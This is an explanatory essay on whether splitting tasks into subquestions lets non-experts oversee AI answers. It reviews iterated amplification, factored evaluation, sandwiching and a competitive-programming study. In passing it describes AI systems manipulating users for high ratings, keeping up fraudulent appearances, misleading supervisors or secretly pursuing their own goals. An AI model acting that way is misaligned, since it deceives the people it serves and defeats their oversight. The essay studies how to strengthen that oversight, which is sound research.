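# If Task Decomposition Mainly Helps Experts, Can It Extend Human Oversight of AI?

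## How decomposition is supposed to extend human oversight

Decomposition means splitting a task, question or argument into smaller parts, answering or checking the parts separately, and recombining the results. AI safety researchers have proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI work that they could not judge as a whole. It is a form of scalable oversight, a family of methods meant to let people supervise AI systems that outperform them at the task.

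In an invented case, a visitor falls on a broken stair in an apartment building and sues the landlord, who replies that the tenant was responsible for the stairs. The landlord repaired the stair a week after the fall, and the visitor's lawyer wants to tell the jury about it. When asked whether the judge may allow this, an AI system answers no, because the rules of evidence keep later repairs away from the jury. A bookkeeper with no legal training has to decide whether that answer is right.

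Read whole, the answer gives her very little to test. It is fluent, and there really is such a rule. Now suppose she gets the same problem as five questions:

1. Did the repair come after the accident?
2. Would the repair have made the accident less likely?
3. What does the visitor's lawyer want to prove with it?
4. Does the landlord dispute that point?
5. Does the rule against later repairs cover evidence offered for that purpose?

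She can answer the first four from the story: the lawyer wants to prove that the landlord controlled the stairs, and the landlord denies it. The fifth is a narrow question of law that she can look up. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the repair cannot be used to prove negligence, but a judge may admit it to prove control if the parties dispute control. So the bookkeeper has caught the AI's mistake. The example makes the method look a little better than it is, because whoever wrote the third question already knew that admissibility depends on what the evidence is meant to prove.

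### Why human approval stops being a reliable signal

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgments of their output, so mistakenly approving one bad answer can encourage more. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where the training signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image or judge whether a car drives well. Other tasks, such as designing a transit system or managing the security of a large computer network, are "beyond human scale" because no single person can take in enough of the situation to judge what the system did. Waiting for results would help in principle, but evidence about a transit system's long-term health takes about ten years to arrive.

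Developers in that position tend to fall back on a proxy, something easy to measure that usually goes along with what they want. Christiano and his co-authors give the example of user satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. A system that optimises hard for satisfaction may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. In the stair example, the proxy is the bookkeeper's approval. Training on that approval rewards answers the bookkeeper finds convincing, and favours correct answers only as far as the bookkeeper can tell them from incorrect ones.

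*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) raises the same worry about forecasts and the policy advice built on them. If people give feedback only on the finished product, they may get work that looks good, and even systematic, but is worse in ways they cannot easily measure. This risk is why *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) sets a demanding standard for scalable oversight. Supervision has to stay reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance, including when a model knows things its supervisors do not or is trying to mislead them.

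Much of the evidence people cite for decomposition comes from rival methods such as open consultancy and debate. In open consultancy, the model chooses the answer it prefers and argues for it to the evaluator, which is roughly what happens when someone asks a chatbot a question and reads the explanation. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) trace the term to Fabien Roger, whose version also trains the model on how well it persuades, but they use it more loosely, without that training. In debate, two AI or human debaters argue for opposing answers before a less informed judge, in the hope that truth has an advantage when an opponent can attack falsehoods.

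Debate can also involve subquestions, so it overlaps somewhat with decomposition. Christiano and colleagues distinguish the two by who answers the subquestions. In their scheme, an independent copy of the AI answers each one, while in a debate, a debater committed to one side answers them. When debate succeeds, it may be more because of the opponent than because the question was split.

### The original claim

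Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed a scheme called iterated amplification, in which a person, H, answers questions with help from an AI system, X. Given a question Q, H thinks of a subquestion that would help, and X answers it. H uses that answer to choose the next subquestion, and after a fixed number of rounds H answers Q. X is then trained to predict the answer H would give with this help.

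X starts out answering at random, so the person, H, does no better with X than alone. X first learns to copy the simple answers that H can give unaided. H can then break a slightly harder question into simple ones for X to answer. Together they do a little better than X alone, and X learns again from their joint answers. If all goes well, repeating this process ends with a system that approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H.

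OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a short companion to the paper, sets two requirements. A person must be able to identify clear smaller components of a piece of the task, and must be able to do very small instances of the task. For network security, someone might split "defend a collection of servers and routers" into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The smallest pieces would be jobs like deciding whether one line in a log file is suspicious.

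The reasoning resembles a proof by induction. If a person can answer the smallest questions, and can always break a larger question into smaller ones and combine their answers correctly, then the person can answer any question of that kind, however large, even one far too hard to answer directly.

The method requires less than this in one respect, because the person doesn't have to coordinate the copies of X efficiently. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, X can still learn from them. But errors accumulate with depth. In the paper's experiments, the pair was slightly less accurate at each level than X was one level below, because each answer relied on several others being right.

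Christiano and his co-authors state that those experiments provide no evidence on whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks. The experiments covered five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph, and a hand-written algorithm split the problems in place of H. X learned each task from between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to that algorithm, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples. This is encouraging for the training loop, given a sound way of splitting the problem.

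The proposal also requires a lot of H, which is easy to miss. The paper calls H an expert and targets tasks that an expert can decompose but cannot solve directly, so H can know a good deal about the subject and still be unable to do the whole task. Combining the subanswers takes judgment as well. Someone comparing two transit designs has to decide which needs matter, how to weigh cost against usefulness and what risks are acceptable, and no list of subanswers settles those questions.

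The research non-profit Ought pursued a version meant for much less qualified people. It defined factored cognition as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks" (quoted in the 2023 course summary *AGISF Week 4*). The hypothesis is that people who each make a small contribution, without knowing the big picture, can together solve difficult problems. The summary illustrates this with a problem about supersymmetry in theoretical physics, which someone ignorant of the field cannot solve in 15 minutes. The question is whether they could with 100 assistants of average knowledge, each with 15 minutes, and whether they could if each assistant had 100 more. The larger group would have 10,100 assistants, none of them physicists, working about 2,500 hours in total.

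Ought also hoped that decomposition would help people check arguments as well as produce them. In 2020, it reported on an experiment in which people judged arguments about film reviews one step at a time. It wrote that it eventually wanted naive judges to spot-check complex arguments from domain experts, even when the judges were entirely unfamiliar with the domain. This claim is bolder than the one about amplifying experts, and the bookkeeper's case depends on it.

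### One evaluator with all the parts, or many with one each

People use "decomposition" to mean two quite different procedures for evaluating AI answers. Suppose the AI in the stair case answered all five questions but got the fifth wrong, claiming that the rule excludes evidence of later repairs no matter what the evidence is used for.

In displayed decomposition, the bookkeeper sees the AI's answer together with the five questions, and she still judges the answer as a whole. She can check all of the questions, check only one, or just read them and go with her first impression. Recchia and colleagues tested this kind of arrangement on topics that included evidence law. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4 and six questions, also written by GPT-4, that they could research to find out whether the answer was right.

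In factored evaluation, each person judges only part of the AI's argument. Five people each receive one question, the AI's answer to it and the supporting material. A sixth assumes that all five answers are true and judges whether the conclusion follows. A fixed method then combines their verdicts. Ought used a "weakest-link" method, which accepts a claim only if the judges find every step likely to be valid. Here the person with the fifth question looks up the rule and rejects that step, so the method rejects the whole answer, although none of the six has to understand the lawsuit.

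The two procedures can fail in different ways. With displayed decomposition, a confident overall answer can still sway the evaluator. Recchia and colleagues discuss two reasons to expect this: people tend to assume that machine-generated solutions are correct, and they favour information that fits what they already believe. Factored evaluation keeps the overall answer from each judge, but this also makes it hard for any judge to notice that the decomposition left out a question. Factored evaluation also needs very accurate judgments of each step. If each judge independently accepts a sound step 95% of the time, all six judges of a sound six-step argument will accept their steps only about 74% of the time.

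Someone also has to divide the task into parts, and the sources differ on who does it. In iterated amplification, the person being helped writes the subquestions. Recchia and colleagues had the model write them, and Ought had someone who had read the full review build the argument. An informed third party who divides the task contributes some of the competence behind the result. If the model under evaluation divides it, the evaluator is relying on that model's subquestions to expose its own weaknesses.

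Decomposition has other uses that are easy to confuse with oversight. It can make a model more accurate. When Reppert and colleagues broke up the task of describing the placebo used in a clinical trial, accuracy rose from 25% to 65%. The supervisors in that work were the developers, who always had the correct answers. Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported in 2023 that decomposition can also make a model's stated reasoning more faithful to what produced its answer, but that does not show that people can judge the reasoning.

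### Testing oversight while experts are still available

Scalable oversight is hard to test directly because if a system outperforms everyone, nobody can check the supervisors' work. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this, known as sandwiching, which uses tasks where the model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert.

Bowman and colleagues describe the three roles. The non-experts understand the task but lack some crucial knowledge or skill, and they try to get reliable performance out of the model using the oversight technique being tested. The model has most or all of the relevant ability but can't be relied on to use it properly. The experts take part only at the end, when they assess how well the non-experts did. In Cotra's illustration, non-clinicians try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a clinician or the medical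 literature. In the stair case, the bookkeeper would use her questions to work through the AI's answers, and an evidence lawyer would then grade her verdicts.

The long-run aim is a technique that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, with nobody to check the result. Simpler versions of the design use an existing answer key instead of experts, as Bowman and colleagues did when they tested unstructured conversation with a model.

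Sandwiching measures how close non-experts with an aid come to the expert standard. The experts never use the aid, so sandwiching does not show whether they would have gained more from it than the non-experts did.

### What a non-expert may lack

"Non-expert" here means a person who cannot reliably judge the task unaided, which can happen for at least four reasons. The bookkeeper may lack knowledge because she has never heard of the exception for disputed control. She may lack the skill to tell whether these facts fall under the rule, even with the rule in front of her. She may lack time if she has five minutes for a question she could settle in an afternoon. Or she may lack access to the source because nobody has shown her the case file.

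Experiments create these conditions in different ways. Bowman and colleagues used specialised exam questions, which mostly test knowledge, and reading-comprehension questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Educated adults can answer the comprehension questions after reading for 15 to 30 minutes, so participants were given only five minutes. Ought's judges could have understood a full film review, but they saw only selected quotes from it.

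Decomposition can most easily help people who lack time or access to a source. Splitting a long document among several readers saves each of them time, and a well-chosen extract can partly make up for not having the source. Missing knowledge is harder to make up for, because splitting a question helps only if the pieces require less knowledge than the whole or direct the person to something she can look up and understand. Missing skill may be the hardest. *AGISF Week 4* mentions the 1999 online chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a large team of amateurs, even though strong players were helping to coordinate them. One match is weak evidence, but it fits the suspicion that some expertise can't be divided into pieces that beginners can supply.

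An evidence lawyer might benefit more from the five questions than the bookkeeper does, because the lawyer would see that the third question matters most and would notice if it were missing. If decomposition generally helps mainly people who could already judge the task, can it still extend human oversight to tasks that its users could not otherwise judge?

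## The argument from who benefits, premise by premise

Suppose experiments keep finding that decomposition helps an evidence lawyer more than it helps the bookkeeper. A sceptic could argue from that as follows:

1. Decomposition extends oversight beyond human competence only if it makes people who could not judge a task able to judge it.
2. Its measured gains go mainly to people who could already judge the task.
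3. On tasks beyond human competence, everyone is in the position of today's non-expert.
4. So its measured gains are no evidence that it extends oversight that far.

This conclusion is weak because it concerns only the evidence. The premises don't support the strong conclusion, that decomposition cannot extend oversight beyond human competence. If non-experts gain nothing in an experiment, the subquestions may have been poor, or the participants may have had too little time. To reach the strong conclusion, the sceptic would need a reason why every way of splitting a task must fail. Someone who accepts the weak conclusion can still believe that decomposition extends oversight, perhaps because they find the reasoning behind iterated amplification persuasive, but they can't cite the lawyer's improvement as evidence.

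Even the weak conclusion goes slightly beyond the premises. Under Premise 2, the gains go "mainly" to people who could already judge the task, but the conclusion is that none of the gains count as evidence. If the bookkeeper improves a little, that is some evidence, however much more the lawyer improves, so the premises justify setting aside only the lawyer's gains.

### Judging more, or judging what one could not

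An aid extends a person's competence if it lets her judge answers that she could not judge reliably before. It extends her capacity if it lets her judge more answers of a kind she could already handle, or judge them faster. Researchers use "scalable oversight" for both. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a shortage of capacity, in which a person could judge an AI agent's work if she spent a few hours on it, but nobody has hours to spend on every training example. Bowman and colleagues describe a shortage of competence. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate as separate challenges.

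The two problems may not be equally hard. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes mistakes caused by limited time, attention or care as tractable. It describes people's inability to evaluate difficult tasks as fundamental, because people can still give poor feedback even with perfect information and plenty of time.

The distinction in premise 1 is correct. If decomposition lets the lawyer check 300 answers a week instead of 100, she still isn't judging anything she couldn't judge before. But when experts are scarce, the extra checking is quite valuable. Suppose one in 1,000 of an AI system's legal answers contains a dangerous error that she would recognise. A random sample of 100 answers has about a 10% chance of containing at least one such error, and a sample of 300 has about a 26% chance.

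She would still miss most rare errors. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly argues that even if assistance lets people determine whether any given action by a very powerful model is acceptable, checking every action will cost too much, and limited checking may not prevent rare but serious failures. The paper describes delegating much of the work to cheaper, less accurate AI judges. Faster experts could help train and spot-check those judges, but this doesn't help with an error that the lawyer would overlook even with the answer in front of her.

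Experts can also use their time to make novices more competent. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that work done in advance can make checking much easier, as when someone writes good test cases for a coding problem. Similarly, an evidence lawyer could write one set of questions for hundreds of bookkeepers. The bookkeepers might then be able to judge answers that only lawyers could judge before, but those answers were always within human competence. Their success would be evidence about superhuman tasks only by analogy, and the argument depends on premise 3 for that analogy.

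The distinction between capacity and competence is less clear when a task is too big for one person. A thousand people could each check part of a large network's logs, using only skills they already have, and together reach a verdict that none of them could reach alone. For such tasks, premise 1 holds only if "people" includes teams. Iterated amplification was meant for tasks like this. Even an expert could not judge such a task alone, so her gains would count in favour of decomposition.

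### What a person could already judge

"Could already judge the task" can mean at least three things. A person might be able to judge the whole answer, as the lawyer can, or the separate steps, as the bookkeeper can once she looks up the rule. Or she might be able to judge how the steps fit together, which in the stair case means knowing that the purpose of the evidence determines whether the jury may hear it.

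The argument works only if the people whom decomposition helps could already judge the whole answer unaided. If it improves their verdicts, it has probably made them faster or more careful. But if it helps people who could judge only the steps, it has extended oversight as its supporters promised. An experimenter who sorts participants by profession or general skill may put both kinds of people in the expert group. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024), for example, experts working without the aid failed to repair more than two in five of the AI-written programs, so it would be wrong to assume they could already handle every program in the study.

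Premise 2 also depends on what counts as a gain. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared unaided raters with raters who worked through a model's subtasks, many of which the model had already filled in. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 62.5% to 64.5%, but on questions the model had answered wrongly on its own, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The comparison was observational, so it doesn't establish that the aid caused the drop. Still, people who agree more often with a fairly good model can score higher while catching fewer of its mistakes. For oversight, premise 2 should be about who gets better at catching mistakes, because a difference in overall accuracy may only reflect who defers more.

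### A Sudoku, a proof and a diagnosis

Whether decomposition should help a novice depends on what the task requires. Wei uses Sudoku as an example of a puzzle that is slow to solve but trivial to check. Checking a filled-in grid splits into 27 small jobs, one for each row, column and box, plus a comparison with the printed clues. A novice who couldn't solve the puzzle can do all of this in a few minutes, and she can tell from the rules that she has left nothing out.

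Splitting up the check of a finished Sudoku grid may save a weak solver some time and keep her from losing her place. It adds almost nothing to her competence, because she could already judge the whole grid. An experiment that sorted people by how well they solve Sudoku would therefore label some good checkers as non-experts. If the AI also claims that the puzzle has no other solution, she can't check that from the finished grid alone. She would have to rule out every alternative.

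Decomposition is more promising for a 2,000-line proof in which each inference is no harder than school algebra. A novice who reads it from start to finish soon gets lost and can't tell why anyone would take that route, but she can check that any one line follows from the lines it cites. If the proof is written out in full, the only other thing to check is that the last line states the theorem, so she doesn't have to understand the strategy.

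Decomposition should help the novice a great deal here, possibly more than it helps a mathematician who could have followed the proof anyway. A very patient novice might have managed alone, but only by decomposing the proof herself. Factored evaluation also suits the task, since 2,000 people could each check one line. Under a weakest-link rule, though, a single careless rejection would cause a sound proof to be rejected.

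The example makes decomposition look more useful than it is in one way. Software can check a proof that spells out every inference, so the people are barely needed. But proofs that mathematicians write for one another usually skip steps, and readers need training to fill them in.

The third case is a hypothetical diagnosis. A 71-year-old woman has a throbbing headache on one side of her head, feels sick and finds bright light painful. An AI system diagnoses migraine, citing those symptoms and a medical reference that lists them as typical. A novice can confirm every step, but the answer leaves out that she has never had headaches like this before and that her jaw aches when she chews. At her age, those facts should make a doctor suspect giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness without prompt treatment.

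Decomposition probably won't help the novice here, and it may do harm. She may become more confident in a wrong diagnosis because each step she checks is true. A doctor may benefit, because checking the symptoms quickly leaves more time to think about what is missing. Adding a subquestion about what else might cause the headache, and what rules those causes out, would help, but the novice still couldn't tell whether the reply covered every serious possibility.

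Ought ran into the same difficulty in its film-review experiment, where the judges needed no specialist knowledge. Under the settings Ought used to study errors, factored evaluation wrongly accepted 9 of the 25 false claims. In 8 of those 9 cases, the judges did not notice that key evidence was missing.

One of the false claims, in simplified form, was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. None showed that the reviewer was excited because of the politics, and in fact the reviewer cared about the film's artistic take on history. Ought had a second reader supply rebuttals, but only as quotations from the review, so the second reader had no way to point out this gap.

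A decomposition can even leave out the question that matters most. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had GPT-5-mini split questions into parts and pass the low-confidence ones to raters without specialist expertise. Accuracy didn't improve on any of three sets of deception-detection tasks. The model's subtasks covered the surface content of the conversations, such as gardening advice, and none addressed whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

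Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on reading-comprehension questions about long texts and fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. These figures are rough because they come from only 122 test questions across eight datasets. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether raters saw the model's proposed answers, so it is hard to say how much deference contributed.

An aid has an expertise-dependent benefit when it improves the judgments of people competent at the task more than those of people who are not. The diagnosis should produce that pattern, but the proof might well produce the opposite. So evidence for premise 2 in one field may be of little use in judging it in another, and much depends on which case future oversight resembles.

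There is some reason to expect AI oversight to resemble the diagnosis. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers how people would decide whether a new AI agent is secretly pursuing its own goals. They would have to combine many research results into one estimate of the risk, which could be badly wrong even if every result were sound.

But the results may share assumptions and methods, so they can all mislead in the same way. Suppose each of ten tests has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous agent. The chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion if the tests are independent, but it could still be 10% if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods such as debate can handle this well. A novice could confirm all ten results and still not know which probability applies.

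### Whether a specialist becomes a layperson

Premise 3 treats a specialist facing a superhuman answer like a layperson today. A lawyer reading a superhuman legal analysis would still have some advantages over the bookkeeper. The lawyer could look for contradictions, try the reasoning on settled cases and ask about considerations that lawyers usually raise. She could also refuse to approve anything she couldn't follow, though she would reject some correct answers. If these general checking skills are enough to make decomposition useful to her, the sceptic can't dismiss the gains that experts show today as irrelevant.

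In other ways, she might be worse off than the bookkeeper is now. The rule the bookkeeper needs is in a book, and other people know how to apply it. A superhuman answer might depend on something no person has worked out, so she would have nowhere to look it up and nobody to ask.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that if developers train AI research agents to win human approval, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Some may not look like human mistakes. In one of their examples, an agent names a test file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

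A reviewer would grasp that problem as soon as someone mentioned it, but might never think to check a file name. A good subquestion could prompt that check, so a specialist could still catch a mistake that is alien. Bowkis and colleagues also expect that some solutions may rely on arguments that humans cannot follow. General checking skills would be much less useful there, because the specialist couldn't understand the error even after someone pointed it out.

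A specialist may also be competent in one part of a task and a layperson in the rest. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses tasks that no single expert can verify from end to end. It divides supervision by field and collects "complementary labels", which rule out a wrong answer without giving the right one. For instance, a heart specialist might be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what is wrong with the patient. The paper distinguishes this method from decomposition because it keeps the task whole and can be used where tasks are hard to split. Still, the method suggests that "everyone is a non-expert" is too simple a description of tasks beyond human competence.

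Premise 3 is more plausible when it is about particular judgments. If a verdict depends on one judgment that nobody is equipped to make, a specialist's other skills won't help her make it. But if the task is superhuman mainly because it is long or spans many fields, she and her colleagues may still have most of the expertise they need. The premise also assumes that results from today's experiments carry over to both kinds of task, which is a separate question.

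### What a larger gain for experts leaves open

An aid can help experts more than non-experts and still help non-experts enough to supervise. Suppose a supervisor is useful once she judges at least 90% of difficult answers correctly. One aid raises lawyers from 60% to 98% and bookkeepers from 55% to 92%. The lawyers gain slightly more, but the bookkeepers are now good enough. Another aid raises lawyers from 60% to 63% and bookkeepers from 55% to 65%. The bookkeepers gain more from this aid, but they are still not accurate enough to be useful supervisors.

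So the sceptic needs to show how accurately non-experts judge with the aid, as well as who gains more from it. The sceptic also needs to compare the non-experts' accuracy with the deference baseline, which is the accuracy an evaluator would reach by always accepting the model's answer. If the model is right 92% of the time, a non-expert can score 92% without reading anything.

The accuracy needed depends on the use. Christiano and colleagues require only a slight improvement per round, but a final check before releasing a dangerous system would have to be much more reliable.

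The sceptic could reasonably reply that if an aid works better the more its user already knows, its benefit may keep shrinking as tasks move further from anything people understand. The bookkeepers' 92% comes from a subject that is difficult for them but well understood by others, so it might not hold for those more distant tasks. To settle this, researchers would have to measure gains at several distances from a person's competence, because comparing one group of experts with one group of non-experts can't show how quickly the benefit fades.

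Another reply is that findings about displayed decomposition may not carry over to factored evaluation. If non-experts gain nothing when they can see the overall answer, that may be partly because the answer sways them. They might do better if each checked a single step without seeing the overall answer. The experts' gains may not carry over either, because a lawyer who can no longer see the whole case loses the overview that made the subquestions useful to her.

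This reply is convincing for the long proof, where a judge needs only the line she is checking and the lines it cites. It is much less convincing for the diagnosis. Whoever judges the last step still has to notice that nobody mentioned the patient's jaw, and factored evaluation would make that harder by showing the judge even less of the patient's file.

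## Measuring who gains, with a worked case from competitive programming

Testing whether decomposition mainly helps people who were already competent requires giving the same aid to a stronger group and a weaker one. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues did this in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*. Competitive programmers write short programs to solve precisely stated puzzles, and an automatic judge runs each program on a set of test inputs.

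### Repairing a flawed program

Wen and colleagues recruited 30 Python programmers, mostly college students, who worked 177 hours in total. The researchers used a survey to sort them into experts and non-experts, then checked the sorting with a warm-up test. The 11 experts could solve the hard problems on LeetCode, a website of graded programming exercises, and six of them had won medals at national or international programming olympiads. The 19 non-experts could solve LeetCode's medium problems but rarely its hard ones. They lacked skill, rather than knowledge of Python or access to the whole problem.

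GPT-4 wrote programs for 216 competition-level problems. The researchers dropped every problem it had solved and drew 30 at random from the rest, so every program had at least one mistake for participants to repair. Without the aid, participants saw the program as GPT-4 wrote it, and with the aid, they saw the same program divided into short functions, each with a description of its subtask. This is displayed decomposition, except that the person repairs the program instead of judging it.

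A model that rewrites a program might also fix it, which would make the aid look better than it was. To prevent this, the researchers compared both versions' outputs on the test cases and rejected any decomposition that behaved differently from the original. If eight retries failed, the participant got the original program.

### Choosing a decomposition by its effect on people

There are many ways to divide a program. To compare them, Wen and colleagues defined the "assistive value" of a decomposed program A as

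η(A) = ∫₀ᵀ eval(Aₜ) dt

Here Aₜ is the program after someone has spent time t repairing it, T is the length of the session, and eval is the share of test cases the program passes. The value is the area under a graph of quality against time.

Suppose a program passes 40% of its tests at the start of a 30-minute session. If a participant fixes it completely after 20 minutes, the value is 0.4 × 20 + 1 × 10 = 18. If another decomposition lets her finish after five minutes, the value is 0.4 × 5 + 1 × 25 = 27. But if a decomposition lets her reach 60% immediately but no further, the value is also 18, so a quick partial repair can receive the same value as a slow complete one.

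To learn what raises this value, the researchers had people repair programs under different decompositions and write down what helped or got in their way. They chose five pairs of decompositions, each with a better and a worse one, and used them, along with people's comments on both, as examples in prompts for three steps. In the critique step, a model predicts what a person would dislike about a new decomposition. In the refine step, it rewrites the decomposition to address that criticism. In the rank step, it picks the most promising of several rewrites.

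The experiment also included two simpler ways of dividing a program. A "heuristic" method moved every if-statement and loop into its own function, on the theory that branching code is hard to follow. A "vanilla" method gave GPT-4 a few examples written by the researchers and had it divide the program. People did better with the decompositions that drew on human repair experience than with either of these. Finer splitting does not explain the improvement, since the heuristic method produced the most functions, an average of 5.2 per program on one set of problems compared with 4.3 for the best method.

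Seeing the parts sometimes helped people find a mistake in the whole program. In one program, two special cases had their own functions, and people quickly realised that a third was missing. In another, about opening and closing doors, the function names showed that the program treated each door separately, although the puzzle connected them. Decomposition helped these programmers notice an omission, but it probably wouldn't do so for the novice reading the headache diagnosis. The programmers knew that such puzzles have special cases, and they could see from repeated test failures that something was still wrong.

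### The same results on several scales

Without the aid, experts repaired 17 of the 30 programs (56.7%) well enough to pass every test, and with it they repaired 27 (90%). Non-experts went from 9 (30%) to 19 (63.3%). Both groups also worked faster with the aid. Non-experts, for instance, took 40 minutes to pass an average of 68% of test cases without it and 12 minutes with it.

Which group gained more depends on the arithmetic:

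| Measure of the gain | Experts | Non-experts | Larger for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points added | 33.3 | 33.3 | Neither |
| Success rate with the aid ÷ success rate without it | 1.6 | 2.1 | Non-experts |
| Share of failures removed | 77% | 48% | Experts |
| Odds ratio | 6.9 | 4.0 | Experts |
| Speed-up | 2.4 times | 3.3 times | Non-experts |

The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, and the odds ratio is the odds with the aid divided by the odds without it. For experts, the odds ratio is 27/3 divided by 17/13.

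The measures disagree because the groups started from different places. Experts began with 13 failures and non-experts with 21, and the aid removed ten from each group. The paper's summary, that people solve "33.3% more problems", can mislead because the increase is in percentage points. Non-experts solved more than twice as many problems with the aid as without it.

Medical statisticians know that whether a treatment affects two groups equally can depend on the scale used. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* gives an example in which a treatment raises an outcome from 5 to 10 in one group and from 15 to 20 in another. It adds five in both groups, but doubles the outcome in the first and increases it by a third in the second. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives a formula that tests for a difference on the additive scale. For the programmers, the formula is the experts'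 success rate with the aid, minus the experts' rate without it, minus the non-experts' rate with it, plus the non-experts' rate without it. The result is 90 − 56.7 − 63.3 + 30 = 0, so the aid and expertise show no interaction on that scale.

According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, if a treatment and a trait both affect an outcome, the treatment's effect will differ with the trait on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. Decomposition and expertise both affect whether a repair succeeds. Groups with different levels of expertise will therefore benefit unequally on at least one of these scales, and a reader who wants to show unequal benefit can always choose that one.

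So whether decomposition mainly helps experts in these results depends on the scale chosen. The sceptic would have a stronger case if the experts had improved and the non-experts had gained nothing, because then every measure of success in the table would favour experts.

The same problem affects *Show Me Why It's Correct* (2025), which tested a tool for choosing among machine-written bug fixes. The tool, which is not a form of decomposition, shows side by side how each candidate fix changes the values inside a running program. All 28 participants picked the right fix with it, compared with 20 without it. The paper concludes that the tool makes good use of programming expertise, because students with more than five years' experience finished about 36% faster with it than students with two to five years. But they were also about 36% faster without it. Each group took nearly 50% longer without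 the tool, so the proportional benefit was almost equal, and the less experienced students saved more minutes.

### Which scale fits which decision

Suppose a manager has 100 faulty programs and can give the aid to only one of two teams. She wants the most additional repairs, so percentage points are the right measure. On these results, either team would repair about 33 more programs, so the choice makes no difference.

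A developer collecting good programs to train a model can instead throw away failed repairs, if the tests catch them all. The developer then cares about the number of attempts per success, which the aid reduces from 3.3 to 1.6 for non-experts and from 1.8 to 1.1 for experts. The right measure here is the ratio of success rates with and without the aid, which is higher for non-experts and so favours giving the aid to them. The speed-up also matters if the developer pays by the hour.

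The proportional cut in failures is more informative when failures do damage and nobody can catch them. Imagine a system that needs five repaired programs to work, with each repair succeeding or failing independently. Aid would raise experts' chance of producing a working system from 6% to 59%, and non-experts' chance from 0.2% to 10%. The same 33-point gain in the success rate of each repair helps a group much more when it is already close to reliable.

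Few oversight decisions depend on the odds ratio. It is convenient in statistical models because it has no ceiling, but *Distributional interaction* warns that odds ratios can mislead people judging whether two causes interact. The paper also calls the choice of scale controversial in epidemiology, though it finds the case for the additive scale persuasive for judging whether two causes reinforce each other.

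The comparison is also less precise than it looks in the table. If the aided experts had failed on just two more problems, their odds ratio would have been 3.8, slightly below the non-experts'. If we treat the 30 problems as independent trials, a rough 95% interval for the difference between the groups' gains extends about 30 percentage points on either side of zero. The equal gains of 33.3 points are therefore weak evidence that the aid helps both groups equally.

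### Larger benefits on harder problems

Decomposition hardly helped on problems that took non-experts less than 25 minutes, but it helped a great deal on those that took them more than 40. This is encouraging for oversight, which is most needed on hard tasks. But part of the pattern may be an artefact. People had little room to improve on the easy problems. And if the researchers sorted problems by the same unaided repairs they compared with the aided ones, some problems would have counted as hard only because the people who got them were unusually slow that day.

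The time limit is also unclear. Participants were instructed to stop after 30 minutes on a problem, yet the paper reports unaided repairs that took over an hour.

### Matching unaided experts without closing the gap

Experts led non-experts by 26.7 points when neither group had the aid, and by the same margin when both had it. The paper's most quoted result, which Wen and colleagues describe as "bridging the expertise gap", is that non-experts with the aid matched experts without it (19 problems to 17).

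Whether the gap changed at all also depends on the scale. Experts succeeded 1.9 times as often as non-experts without the aid and 1.4 times as often with it, so the gap narrowed on that measure. But non-experts failed 1.6 times as often as experts without the aid and 3.7 times as often with it, so it widened when measured by failures.

The match is still useful to a company that can't hire enough experts, because it can get about the same number of repairs from non-experts with the aid. But for tasks where nobody is an expert, the result has to be good enough, and matching unaided experts doesn't show that it is. Unlike in sandwiching, the standard here came from the tests, and unaided experts fell well short of it, failing on 13 of the 30 problems. The aided non-experts failed on 11.

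### People could not predict what would help them

Wen and colleagues also showed programmers pairs of decompositions and asked which would make repair easier, without having them do the repair. A majority vote of three programmers picked the better one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 picked it 66.7% of the time with no examples and 78.1% after seeing examples from real repairs.

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, found much the same with a simpler task. They gave 126 people step-by-step plans, written by language models, for answering 300 maths and trivia questions. The plans broke each question into subtasks but gave no answers. People first said which of two plans they thought would help more, then worked with one assigned at random. The plan most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52.0% of maths questions and 55.7% of trivia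 questions. Individuals did about equally well whether or not they got the plan they preferred.

Some of the bad choices are easy to understand. For a question about the director Andrew Stanton's notable works, people preferred a plan that asked for his "biggest box office hit" to one that asked for his "major films". Several typed that phrase into the search tool and reached the wrong page. Others preferred shorter plans or, in trivia, plans that repeated words from the question.

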